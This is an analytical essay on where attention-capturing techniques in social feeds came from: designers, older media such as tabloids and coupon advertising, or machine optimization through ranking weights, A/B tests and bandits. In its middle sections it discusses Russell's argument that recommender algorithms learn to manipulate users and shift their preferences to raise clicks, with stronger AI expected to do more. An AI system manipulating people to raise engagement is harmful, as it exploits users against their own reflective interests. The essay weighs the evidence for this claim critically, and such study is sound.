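# Where attention-capturing techniques came from: human design, older media or machine optimization

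## What an attention exploit is and why its origin matters

Social media feeds, video sites and news apps mostly make their money from advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. They have built up many techniques for making people stay. Designers invented some of these, while others are older than computers and come from newspapers, television and casinos. Some may have come from automated systems that showed many things to many people, kept whatever held their attention, and so spread techniques that no person had planned. How many techniques came from automated systems matters beyond social media, because several writers on AI treat the feeds as an early example of what machines can learn to do to people.

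An ordinary session mixes all of these. Someone on a bus opens an app and drags the page down to refresh it. Sometimes something good appears, but often nothing does. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, compared the gesture to a slot machine in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee (2019). The page has no bottom, and when one video ends the next begins. Designers built those features. Further down, a headline promises a shocking secret about an actor, which a tabloid editor of a century ago would have recognised. Below it is an advertisement with a close-up of toenail fungus.

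The fungus advertisement is the odd one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that such advertisements almost certainly result from automated optimization of the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times an item appeared. Because hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, the system records a success if one person in a thousand clicks on the fungus out of morbid curiosity. It doesn't record how many people recoiled.

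### When holding attention becomes an exploit

An *attention exploit* is a technique that gets people to look, click or stay beyond what they would endorse on reflection. A good novel also keeps people up too late, but most readers would not regret it, so for them the novel is not an exploit. The same feature can be an exploit for one user and a convenience for another, and researchers cannot tell which from a log of clicks.

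One objection is that high engagement (measured responses such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and return visits) may simply mean that people are getting what they want. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people return more often as well as stay longer. This gives the objection some support, because returning the next day is a more deliberate act than continuing to scroll.

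The main reply concerns how platforms know what people want. They infer it from what people do, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, point out that many users seem to regret the time they spend, and trace the problem to the assumption itself, beyond any one company's incentives. Mark Zuckerberg conceded a version of this in 2018, saying that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook permits "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content" (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users directly and found that they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking had picked for them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You'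 Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a new study of X, formerly Twitter, with the similar finding that the ranking treats outrage as interest.

That is decent evidence that what people click on differs from what they want for some kinds of content, especially politics, but not that they would reject their feeds as a whole. Surveys also have a weakness, since people may describe the reader they would like to be. So people often disagree about whether to call a technique an "exploit", even when they agree that it works.

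### Three origins, and why they overlap

A technique is *designed* if people conceived it and built it into a product. Infinite scroll is the usual example, and patents and court records document its history. A technique is *inherited* if older media or gambling used it before anyone used it online, as with sensational headlines. It is *machine-surfaced* if it became common because an automated system selected it, without anyone planning it.

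One case from Facebook looks machine-surfaced. In 2018 the company changed its ranking to show more posts from friends and family and fewer from media and brands. The new formula gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. According to Narayanan, who worked partly from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked, posts that provoked outrage and division then reached more people, the opposite of the intended effect. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high.

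Techniques are hard to sort by origin because each has passed through two steps. *Proposal* produces variants, and *selection* keeps those that score well. People or machines can do either step. At a newspaper, reporters propose headlines and an editor selects. In an online headline test, writers still propose but software selects. In a ranked feed, millions of users propose variants without knowing that they are in a test. Generative models can now write the variants too, which would leave both steps to machines.

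People also watch what the machine rewards and supply more of it. Once Facebook's ranking gave comments so much weight, publishers who knew how to start a quarrel had an advantage, and Narayanan notes that Fox News had long posted divisive items to draw comments. Picking a fight to draw a crowd is an inherited technique, but its share of the feed may be machine-surfaced. Pull-to-refresh likewise combines a designed gesture with an inherited pattern of reward. Because a technique can carry two labels, it helps to ask who contributed what at each step.

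### How a recommender ranks a feed

A *recommender* is software that predicts how a user will respond to each available item and ranks the items by those predictions. X has published the code behind its For You feed, so anyone can inspect the steps.

The software first collects candidate posts. X (2026) describes two main sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that a similarity search retrieves from the whole site. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the August 2026 code, puts the combined total at a few thousand posts per request.

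A model trained on past behaviour then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. It outputs about sixty probabilities, including the chances that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, block its author or report it. Narayanan explains that these predictions are based on how similar users responded to similar posts.

Next the software turns those predictions into one number, by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results:

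score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight on that action. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. The table uses four of these weights, with invented probabilities for a pleasant landscape photograph and an angry political post.

| Action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: contribution | Angry post: probability | Angry post: contribution |
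|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.0003 | −0.070 |
| Score | | | 0.088 | | 0.120 |

The angry post ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the predicted chance of a report rose from 3 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, the post's score would drop to 0.073 and the photograph would rank higher.

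Finally, the software sorts the posts by score, after some adjustments on X. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75%. The software then selects the top 50 posts and shows 35 of them.

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action. The formula does not count reports or likes that have already happened, so the claim that circulated about one report cancelling 468 likes is a misreading. That figure comes from dividing the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence.

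People set these weights and keep changing them. In early December 2026 Peter Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for a like had changed to 0.708, and the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72. But nobody wrote a rule about anger or fungus. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, and Narayanan observes more generally that platforms use psychologists' knowledge in designing interfaces but put very little of it into ranking. In the example, the angry post comes first because users have replied to such posts before and because somebody set the weight of a reply to ten times that of a like.

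The choice of which responses go into the sum therefore matters a great deal. Twitter published its formula in 2023. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan noted with approval that the formula seemed to leave out how long a user would pause on a tweet, since rewarding pauses promotes whatever people cannot help staring at. The August 2026 weights include pause time, at 0.004 per predicted second.

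### How A/B tests and bandits select

Companies use ranking to choose among posts, and *A/B tests* to choose among versions of a headline, a button or the ranking formula itself. In an A/B test, they show randomly chosen users different versions and compare the responses. Suppose 10,000 people see headline A and 200 click, while another 10,000 see headline B and 260 click. The click-through rates are 2.0% and 2.6%. Chance alone would typically move the difference by about 0.2 percentage points, so a gap of 0.6 is probably real. Because the company assigned the headlines at random, the comparison measures the effect of the headline rather than differences between the two audiences. The company can keep B without knowing why more people clicked on it.

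A test of this kind selects only for what it can measure while it runs. Experiments that decide whether to launch a feature typically last one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Narayanan reports that in a much longer Facebook experiment, sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Facebook would have kept the extra notifications if it had relied on a two-week test.

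A *bandit* is an algorithm that shifts traffic towards better-performing versions while the test is still running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines must find the best one without wasting too many coins on the others. One common method keeps a running estimate of each version's click rate and a range of uncertainty around it. For each visitor, the algorithm draws a random plausible value from every range and shows the version with the highest draw. Poor versions soon stop appearing, while uncertain ones are still shown occasionally. A contextual bandit also considers the visitor's situation, so different versions can win for different people. X's code includes a bandit for trying out posts that few people have seen, but it is off by default.

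### From recommenders to more capable AI

With the machinery in view, the argument at stake can be set out:

1. Recommenders are automated searches over human responses.
2. These searches found weaknesses in people that people had not known about.
3. So more capable AI, searching better, will find more.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the best-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that the way to maximize clicks is to change users' preferences until the users become more predictable, and that the algorithms learn to do this. He then extends the argument to stronger systems: "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do."

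Russell has been fairly open about the basis for the claim. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and that the facts are hidden inside the companies. In his *Written Testimony* (2023) to a Senate subcommittee, he cited theoretical analysis and simulations and complained that outsiders cannot run the large experiments that would settle the matter. The models and simulations are a reason to want those experiments, but they do not show that the effect has happened on a real platform.

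Harris gives a similar warning but argues from incentives. His 2019 testimony describes companies moving from slot-machine gestures and endless pages to "likes" and then to algorithmic prediction, and says that AI will get exponentially better at predicting what manipulates people. Harris (2024), in *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, calls social media feeds society's first large-scale contact with AI and generative models the second. In a podcast conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, he says that a race for engagement "would obviously produce" more extreme and outrageous content. If that was obvious beforehand, nobody needed a machine to discover it. Harris may be right about the danger, but his reasoning gives premise 2 very little support.

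In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes but doubts that present ones do. Making a person more predictable is hard, and any gain would probably be too small to detect amid the noise, or compared with the much larger gain from showing people what they already like to click. Introducing someone to a new channel also raises future clicks without changing what the person wants. The ranking formula above partly supports this doubt, since it adds up predicted responses to one post and has no term for making the user easier to predict later. Other systems may account for longer-term effects. A reply to Freitas-Groff's post mentions a Facebook experiment that used reinforcement learning, a method that can plan over several steps, to decide when to send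 notifications.

Narayanan doubts that recommendation systems accurately predict what individual users will engage with. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, because people are not that predictable. He does think the systems are accurate in the aggregate, and that this sometimes makes them dangerous. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, call the evidence for those three popular effects mixed. Stray works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, so this is not a dispute between hostile camps.

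Premise 1 mostly holds, though a recommender usually automates only selection and leaves proposal to people. Origin matters for premise 2. If endless pages account for most of the lost evenings, designers found the weakness, but if unpredictable rewards do, casinos had found it long before. Only techniques surfaced by machines could show that automated search finds something people had missed, and even those may not. The fungus advertisement probably spread because software selected it, but an advertiser supplied the picture, and the pull of morbid curiosity was already well known. A claim of discovery also requires that a search finds no earlier uses and that nobody could have predicted the winner.

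If premise 2 fails, the conclusion could still be true on other grounds, since future systems might search better than today's recommenders do, but there would be no past examples to support it. If machines mostly refine old tricks, regulators and users can work from the known techniques of tabloids, slot machines and television. They couldn't rely on those if machines had already found unknown weaknesses, because the next exploit need not resemble any of them.

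## How to tell a new exploit from a rediscovered one

Whether a machine has found anything new depends partly on how people describe the find. Suppose software tests ten headlines on a news site, and the winner is "What this actor kept in his freezer will shock you". The exact wording is new, but that is true of almost every headline. The psychological mechanism is curiosity, which was already known. People can therefore credit the software by describing the find narrowly or dismiss it by describing the find broadly, without saying anything false.

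### The level of description

Patent lawyers have the same problem, because a patent covers an idea rather than the object the inventor built. Chiang (2009), in *The Levels of Abstraction Problem in Patent Law*, points out that any object contains many ideas at different levels of abstraction. *T.J. Chiang* (2011), a post on the patent-law blog Written Description, uses the Wright brothers as an example. They had built a single glider that could barely fly, and one could read their invention as all flying machines or only as aeroplanes very like their own. Chiang complains that courts pick a level "arbitrarily and silently".

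The most useful level for attention exploits is the reusable technique, an instruction that someone else could follow with different material. "Promise a particular fact and hold it back until the reader clicks" is one such instruction. "Arouse curiosity" is too vague to follow, and the freezer headline fits only one actor. This level is also useful because regulators can restrict a technique, rivals can copy it, and users can learn to spot it. The worry about more capable AI is that it might discover a new technique, such as a way of using fear that people have no practice in resisting.

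According to JPO's *Trilateral Project 24.1-Biotechnology 168*, from a joint project of the Japanese, European and American patent offices, an earlier specific example always defeats a later patent claim to the whole class, but knowledge of a large class does not defeat a claim to one specific member. By the same rule, a single Victorian headline that withheld the crucial fact would refute the claim that software discovered this technique, but the old belief that curiosity sells newspapers would not.

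The rule can change if the class is small. JPO cites an American case in which a skilled practitioner would have pictured all 20 members of a class. Tuning an old technique raises a similar doubt. In *Application of Basil Vivian Aller, Richard Norman Lacey, Reginald Harold Hall* (1955), a US appeals court held that finding the best settings by routine experimentation is not inventive when the general conditions are already known. If software finds that lists of seven items draw more clicks than lists of six, it has only tuned an existing technique.

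There is no single middle level of description, though. "Hold back a fact" and "hold back a fact about a celebrity's body" are both instructions, and the second might look new where the first does not. Researchers can make the choice less arbitrary by writing down their description before they search for earlier uses, then checking whether a slightly broader or narrower one changes the verdict.

A more serious difficulty is that a machine might find something that nobody can put into an instruction. For example, a sequence of forty videos might keep one user awake until three in the morning, but only in that order and only because of what that user watched last month. A search for techniques would miss the sequence because it isn't reusable, yet it is close to what Russell has in mind. Counting techniques therefore tends to understate what machines have found. It still seems the right way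 to judge the record so far, because nobody can compare a discovery with earlier practice without first describing it.

### Prior art and prediction

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, distinguished in *The Creative Mind* (1990) between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that nobody in history had before. A schoolgirl who works out a known proof on her own has been creative, but only in the first sense. A recommender that starts with no information about quarrels and ends up promoting them has similarly rediscovered a known way to attract attention. The claim that machines found unknown weaknesses is about historical novelty, so researchers have to look for *prior art*, or earlier documented use.

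Under the American patent examiners' rule, as the patent firm BlueIron IP reproduces it, an invention lacks novelty only if a single earlier source contains every element of it, though the wording need not match. Applied to exploits, this rule means that a precedent can't be assembled from a tabloid, a casino and a radio serial, and that a new name alone doesn't make a trick new.

One old document can refute a claim that an exploit is new, but no search of prior art can prove the claim, because a record of earlier use may not have been found or may never have been written. Tabloid editors and casino managers, for example, had little reason to publish what worked for them. USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) quotes the US Supreme Court making the same point about inventions, that in many fields people may hardly discuss the obvious techniques.

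For that reason, patent law also requires an invention to be non-obvious. USPTO examiners establish what earlier work contained, how the invention differs from it, and how much skill is ordinary in the field. They then judge whether a person of ordinary skill would have found the invention obvious. This imaginary person knows the field and has "ordinary creativity", so they can put familiar pieces together. A combination is probably obvious if it produces the expected result, even if the pieces come from different industries. Someone who puts a slot machine's reward pattern into a phone app therefore can't claim novelty just because the pattern came from another industry.

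Researchers studying exploits can replace the imaginary person with real people. In a *prediction test*, they show people the competing versions before anyone knows the result, pay them for right answers and compare their success with chance. The predictors can be ordinary users, experienced editors or a general-purpose language model. Headline tests suit this well where a site has kept the losing versions.

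If people can predict the winner, the software probably didn't learn anything they didn't know. They might still never have thought of writing the winning version, because recognising a good idea is easier than having one. A failure to predict is harder to interpret, because the two versions may be so nearly equal that luck decided between them. Language models have trained on years of articles about clickbait, so if a model in 2026 picks the winner of a 2013 headline test, it may be using what people learned from such tests.

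### Transfer to other items and audiences

Before asking whether a technique is new, researchers need to know whether it works, and a single win is poor evidence of that. Suppose a site tests 20 headlines, shows each to 10,000 people, and all 20 have the same true click-through rate of 2%. Chance will move each measured rate by about 0.14 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will typically land about 1.9 times that far above the average, at about 2.26%. That looks like a 13% improvement, but it is entirely due to chance. This false improvement grows as a machine tests more versions.

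A suspected technique can be tested by writing it down as an instruction, applying it to other stories or products, and showing the results to different people. If the gain persists, the technique is real. If it disappears, the original result may have been luck, or the exploit may be real but narrow. It might work on teenagers but not on their parents, or only until everyone has seen it a few times. This test doesn't show whether a technique is new. The oldest techniques probably transfer best to new material and audiences, which may be why they have lasted.

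### What people would have found anyway

Even if a technique has no earlier record, people may have been about to discover it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton later argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. If he was right, people would often have made a machine's discovery themselves within a few years.

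Nobody can rerun the history of the web without optimization software, so the evidence is indirect. If the same technique appeared where no software was selecting, such as in printed leaflets, people could evidently find it unaided. Patent examiners look at whether others had long felt a need and tried and failed to meet it. This kind of evidence could be strong here, because publishers and advertisers had wanted attention for generations and had money to spend on getting it, so a technique they all missed would have been hard to find. USPTO's *Supporting a Rejection Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) also lists automating a manual activity as something that may count against an invention, though not as a fixed rule. Similarly, software that only does an editor's work faster may not have found a new exploit.

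This test sets no time limit, so the claim that "people would have found it eventually" is almost impossible to refute. The claim is also no comfort to anyone exposed to the technique in the meantime. A better measure is how many years sooner the machine found it, though any figure will be partly a guess.

### Dividing the credit between proposal and selection

In most feeds people write the items and software chooses among them. The psychologist Donald Campbell's 1960 description of creative thought gives a reason to credit both. He called it *blind variation and selective retention*: one process produces variants with no information about which will succeed, and another keeps those that do. On this account the knowledge of what works comes from the selection. The advertiser behind the toenail-fungus advertisement, for instance, may have had only patients in mind, and the software's selection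 then showed that healthy people click too. Similarly, under American patent law, the way an inventor arrived at an invention does not count against it.

Campbell's account fits feeds imperfectly because human proposals are seldom blind. A tabloid writer who types "will shock you" has a good idea of how readers will react. Researchers can test how much proposal and selection each contributed by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They can give the same pool of items to human editors, and if the editors choose the same ones as the software, the software added little besides speed. Or they can fill the pool with items from writers who avoid a technique and see whether it emerges through selection anyway.

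Such experiments give the clearest results before publishers adapt to the ranking. Once publishers start producing what the ranking rewards, the pool of content already reflects its earlier selections, and after several rounds it may be impossible to separate the publishers' contribution from the ranking's.

### Judges and mug shots

The strictest application of checks like these is in a study of judges, not feeds. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) aimed to use a prediction algorithm to generate new hypotheses about human behaviour. They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or reoffend.

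The two economists trained a neural network on the mug shots from 22,696 arrests to predict which defendants the judges had jailed, and measured its accuracy on 9,604 others. They left another 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted the article, then repeated the main analyses on them, and the core findings held. This guards against mistaking a chance result for a real one, although all the cases came from one county.

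The photograph alone scored 0.625 at predicting judges' detention decisions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model that also had the charge, criminal record, age and gender scored 0.780. The face therefore accounted for about 45% of the full model's gain over guessing (0.125 of 0.280), or about 27% if measured by the share of variance explained. No model could predict most of the variation in judges' decisions. Still, detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants whose faces the network rated riskiest and the quarter it rated safest, compared with only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

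Ludwig and Mullainathan then had to show that the network had found more than what everyone already knew. They collected ratings of skin tone and of four traits that psychologists had already linked to judgments of faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. These ratings, together with age, gender, race and the guesses of ordinary people, explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. When they controlled for all of these factors, the relation between the network's prediction and the judge's decision fell only from 0.70 to 0.62.

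A list of known factors can leave something out, including knowledge people can use but can't express. To cover anything missing from the research literature, researchers paid people online to look at pairs of mug shots, matched by gender, race and age, and guess which defendant the judge had jailed. Each participant saw 50 pairs, learned the right answer after each one and earned five cents for every correct guess. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance.

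At this stage the economists had a predictor that outperformed people, but no hypothesis, which in their case was the equivalent of a technique. To find one, they used an image generator to make artificial faces, then gradually altered each face to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail while changing the rest of the face as little as possible. In one example the prediction rose from 13% to 41%. They showed pairs of these faces to 54 new participants, who after 30 pairs were correctly picking the face with the higher predicted chance of jail 67% of the time. When asked what differed, nearly 40% named grooming. The economists then repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, and about 22% of the comments mentioned a fuller or heavier face. A separate group rated real mug shots for both features. Judges jailed well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants less often. The gap between the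 top and bottom quarters was 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 for heaviness.

The last check used 15 experts from a public defender's office and a legal aid society. When asked how judges decide, they talked about criminal records, misunderstandings of the law and the social context of crime, but the only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. Their guesses from mug shots were about as accurate as the network's. But a model that combined both sets of guesses explained almost exactly the sum of what each set explained alone, so the experts and the network were apparently using different information.

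A heavy face is a better candidate for a real discovery than grooming. Lawyers have long told clients to shave and wear a suit to court, and a few of the practitioners mentioned grooming after looking at the photographs. Only one mentioned anything like a heavy face. But fifteen experts is a small panel, and people know many things they don't think to list. The economists also didn't prove that either feature makes judges lenient. When they varied the features at random in a laboratory experiment, participants playing the judge were harsher on less groomed and thinner faces, but real judges may behave differently.

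The study gives some direct support to the idea that software can find influences on human decisions that people had missed. But the two new features and all the old ones together explained only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest is surely error, and some may be signal that nobody has put into words. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that their procedure cannot produce concepts people don't yet understand, because people have to name what it finds.

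### What Go players learned from machines

New techniques are easier to tell from rediscovered ones in games, because players have recorded their moves for centuries and the rules define what counts as a win. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It worked out many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later in training came to prefer variations that professionals did not play. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had already surprised professionals in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol with a move that some commentators took for a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a person choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. Professionals have since adopted several of the machines' ideas, so the moves also transfer to human play.

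AlphaGo Zero's search rediscovered corner sequences that human players already knew, then went beyond existing knowledge. Someone who had stopped watching when it found the known sequences could not have told whether it would go further. In self-play, the machine both proposed and selected the moves, so none of the credit belongs to a human writer.

### How much each kind of find should change one's mind

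Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. The hypothesis is that automated search over human responses is able to find exploits that people have missed. To update on a piece of evidence, one multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

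The figures below are illustrative, and they start from a 20% belief in the hypothesis, which is odds of 1 to 4.

| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A find that passes as new | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |
| A rediscovered technique | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 1.1 | 22% |
| A technique that people designed | the same | the same | 1 | 20% |

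A rediscovery is only weak evidence that machines can find exploits, because old tricks work so well that even a weak search would turn them up. Infinite scroll is no evidence at all, because its designers would have invented it whether or not machines can find exploits. So a long list of harmful features doesn't support the hypothesis until somebody has sorted it by origin. Even many rediscoveries together are weak evidence. Ten of them would multiply the odds by about 3.2 if they were independent, but they mostly have the same explanation, so the actual increase is smaller.

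The most important figure in the table is 0.05, the chance that a find passes as new even though the search has no such ability. Careless checking raises that chance, perhaps to 0.25 if researchers skip the archives and ask no experts. The same find would then only double the odds, bringing the belief to 33%. A careful search that finds nothing new is evidence against the ability. With the original figures, it would multiply the odds by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and reduce the belief to 12%, provided the researchers had good enough access to find something if it was there.

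Rediscovery also shows that the search works without anyone supplying the trick. Ludwig and Mullainathan's network received only pixels and still picked up part of what psychologists had learned about faces over decades. They also tested their method on a known feature. Before asking about judges, they altered faces to look older or younger, and participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time. Finding known features is a reason to trust the method more when it finds an unfamiliar one.

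This means a company's feed can end up using a manipulative technique that none of its staff chose, so their good intentions are not much of a safeguard. The evidence for feeds is weaker than for the mug shots or Go, though, because people who knew the old tricks had usually put them into the pool the algorithm selected from.

| Test | What would support a claim of discovery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
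| Prior art | A thorough search finds no earlier use of the technique | Trade knowledge often goes unrecorded |
| Prediction | Users, experts and models cannot pick the winner beforehand | They may fail because luck decided the result |
| Transfer | The technique works on other items and audiences | Real exploits can be narrow, and old tricks transfer too |
| Counterfactual | People with strong motives had looked and missed it | Nobody can rerun history |
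| Division of credit | Machine selection or proposal supplied what people did not know | Writers learn from what the machine rewards |

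## What newspapers, advertising and television had already found

Newspapers, advertisers and broadcasters were selling attention long before online feeds existed, and they left datable examples of most of the techniques people now complain about. Some also left records of how they found them. Publishers watched street sales, advertisers counted coupons, and the makers of a children's programme noted when small children looked away from the screen.

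### Murder, scandal and men on the moon

In November 1849 a huge crowd in London watched the hanging of Maria and Frederick Manning, a married couple who had killed a dinner guest and buried him under the kitchen floor. Street sellers made good money from printed sheets that told the story. The journalist Henry Mayhew, who interviewed such sellers for *London Labour and the London Poor* (1851), put sales of the Manning sheets at 2.5 million. That would be about one for every seven people in England and Wales, so the figure may be exaggerated, but the trade was clearly large. Printers had sold murder ballads since the sixteenth century. Mayhew also met sellers who dealt in "cocks", their word for invented stories that they passed off as news.

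Cheap newspapers took up the same material. Benjamin Day launched the New York *Sun* in 1833 at one cent, when most rivals cost six, and filled much of it with police-court stories about drunks, thieves and quarrelling couples. After the murder of Helen Jewett, a young prostitute, in 1836, James Gordon Bennett of the rival *Herald* went to the brothel, looked at the body and told readers it resembled a marble statue.

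On 25 August 1835 the *Sun* began a series about discoveries that the astronomer John Herschel had supposedly made with a giant telescope in South Africa. The first instalment was mostly about the telescope. Animals appeared on the second day, beavers that walked upright on the third, and people with bats' wings on the fourth. Herschel was a real astronomer and was in South Africa, but a *Sun* editor, Richard Adams Locke, had made up the rest. Day announced that the paper was selling 19,360 copies, more than any other daily in the world. Its circulation had already been growing quickly, so not all of those sales were due to the hoax.

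These examples are precedents for techniques that can be reused. In 1835 Locke invented a marvel and credited it to a distant authority, and anyone with a website can still do the same.

Newspapers printed outrage in bigger type at the end of the nineteenth century, when Joseph Pulitzer's *World* and William Randolph Hearst's *Journal* were competing for New York's readers. The American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, and nobody knew why. Two days later the *Journal* announced across the full width of its front page that an enemy had destroyed the ship, and offered a $50,000 reward. The *World* asked in a headline whether a bomb or torpedo was responsible, which let it make the accusation without stating it as fact. Most historians now doubt that these papers caused the war with Spain that followed. But naming a culprit before the facts were known was a well-established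 way to sell newspapers by 1898, and an angry post that does the same thing today is using an inherited technique.

### Withheld facts and unfinished stories

Newspapers were promising a fact and holding it back, as clickbait headlines do, long before the web. On Saturday 4 July 1885, the *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London evening paper, warned squeamish readers to avoid Monday's issue, without saying what shocking material it would contain. On Monday its editor, W. T. Stead, began publishing an exposé of child prostitution, and crowds fought for copies.

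Advertisements of the 1920s come even closer to the modern form. According to American Heritage (1985), Listerine's advertisers spent a year on awkward attempts before finding a successful formula, under the cryptic title "He Never Knew Why". In 1926 the copywriter John Caples sold a mail-order music course with the headline "They Laughed When I Sat Down at the Piano", followed by "But When I Started to Play!" and no hint of what happened next. Each headline promises one particular fact that people have to read on to learn. When software arrives at this kind of headline, it is therefore a rediscovery, even if the wording is new.

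Serial fiction similarly uses unfinished plots to bring readers back. In 1844 a failing Paris newspaper, *Le Constitutionnel*, paid 100,000 francs to print Eugène Sue's novel *The Wandering Jew* in daily parts, and its circulation reportedly rose from under 4,000 to more than 20,000. In early 1873, a magazine instalment of Thomas Hardy's *A Pair of Blue Eyes* ended with a character literally hanging from a cliff. Such an ending brings readers back the next month, but it can't keep them reading until three in the morning, because the next part has not been published yet.

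Television could remove the wait between programmes. In *Television: Technology and Cultural Form* (1974), the Welsh critic Raymond Williams argued that broadcasters now offered a planned "flow" instead of separate programmes with gaps between them. He observed that viewers who had switched on for one programme found themselves watching the next because it had caught their attention before they could summon the energy to get up. Schedulers already placed a new or weak programme after a popular one for this reason. In 1994 the American network NBC tried to remove the gap by squeezing the closing credits into part of the screen, using the rest to entertain viewers, and going into the next programme without a commercial break.

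Television scheduling and autoplay both start the next programme or video before the viewer has decided to stop. Television was limited by giving everyone the same next programme, so viewers who didn't like it had a reason to stop watching.

### Counting coupons

Much of this involved searching for what worked, though none of it required software. Day sold the *Sun* in bundles to newsboys, who paid in advance and shouted the news in the street, so a dull front page hurt their earnings the same afternoon. Street sales gave editors a new figure every day, but they were a poor experiment because high sales might have come from the headline, a murder in the news or good weather. Television ratings had the same weakness when A. C. Nielsen's company began measuring national audiences in 1950, because a programme's figure depended on its time slot and on what the other channels were showing.

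Advertisers who sold by mail had better evidence. According to *The History of Copytesting*, more than a third of general magazine advertisements carried a return coupon before 1920, mainly as a way to hand out samples. Some advertisers saw that they could also count the returned coupons to measure how well an advertisement worked. By 1912, William Shryer was publishing chapters of records of this kind in *Analytical Advertising*, including "A Two-Inch Copy Record" and "A Four Years' Record". The classic account is by an American copywriter, Hopkins (1923), *Scientific Advertising*.

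To run a coupon test, an advertiser wrote several advertisements for one product, perhaps changing only the headline, and put a coupon for a sample or booklet in each. Each advertisement's coupon carried a different key, such as a department number in the return address, so that a clerk could tell which advertisement had produced each reply. The advertiser divided the cost of the space by the number of replies to get the cost per reply, then waited to see who bought, because an advertisement might attract plenty of people who only wanted the sample. Hopkins based final decisions on the cost per customer or per dollar of sales. The advertiser kept running the best advertisement until a new one did better.

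The cost per reply could vary enormously between advertisements for the same product. One advertiser of a five-dollar article was paying 85 cents per reply. A second writer offered an advertisement that he thought was better, but its replies cost $14.20 each. A third writer's version brought in replies at 41 cents each for two years. At 250,000 replies a year, the first advertisement would cost $212,500, the second about $3.6 million and the third $102,500.

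Two advertisements that run in different weeks may reach different readers, so these comparisons were not always fair. The *split-run* test, which Ogilvy credits to Richard Stanton in *Ogilvy on Advertising*, fixed this problem. Half the copies of a newspaper or magazine carried one headline and half carried the other. Both versions offered a free sample, and the headline that drew more requests won. This was an A/B test in print, though it could compare only two headlines at a time.

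Direct mail allowed more testing. Hopkins describes a magazine that would try 25 letters on a thousand people each before sending the best one to five million. This was a substantial search, though the best of 25 letters, like the best of 20 headlines, may have come out ahead by chance.

For one food company, Hopkins's agency tried more than fifty selling plans in five years, or about one every five weeks, and cut the cost of selling by 75%. A website that completes each test in an hour could try fifty in a little over two days. This difference in speed is the best reason to expect machine optimization to achieve more than coupon testing did.

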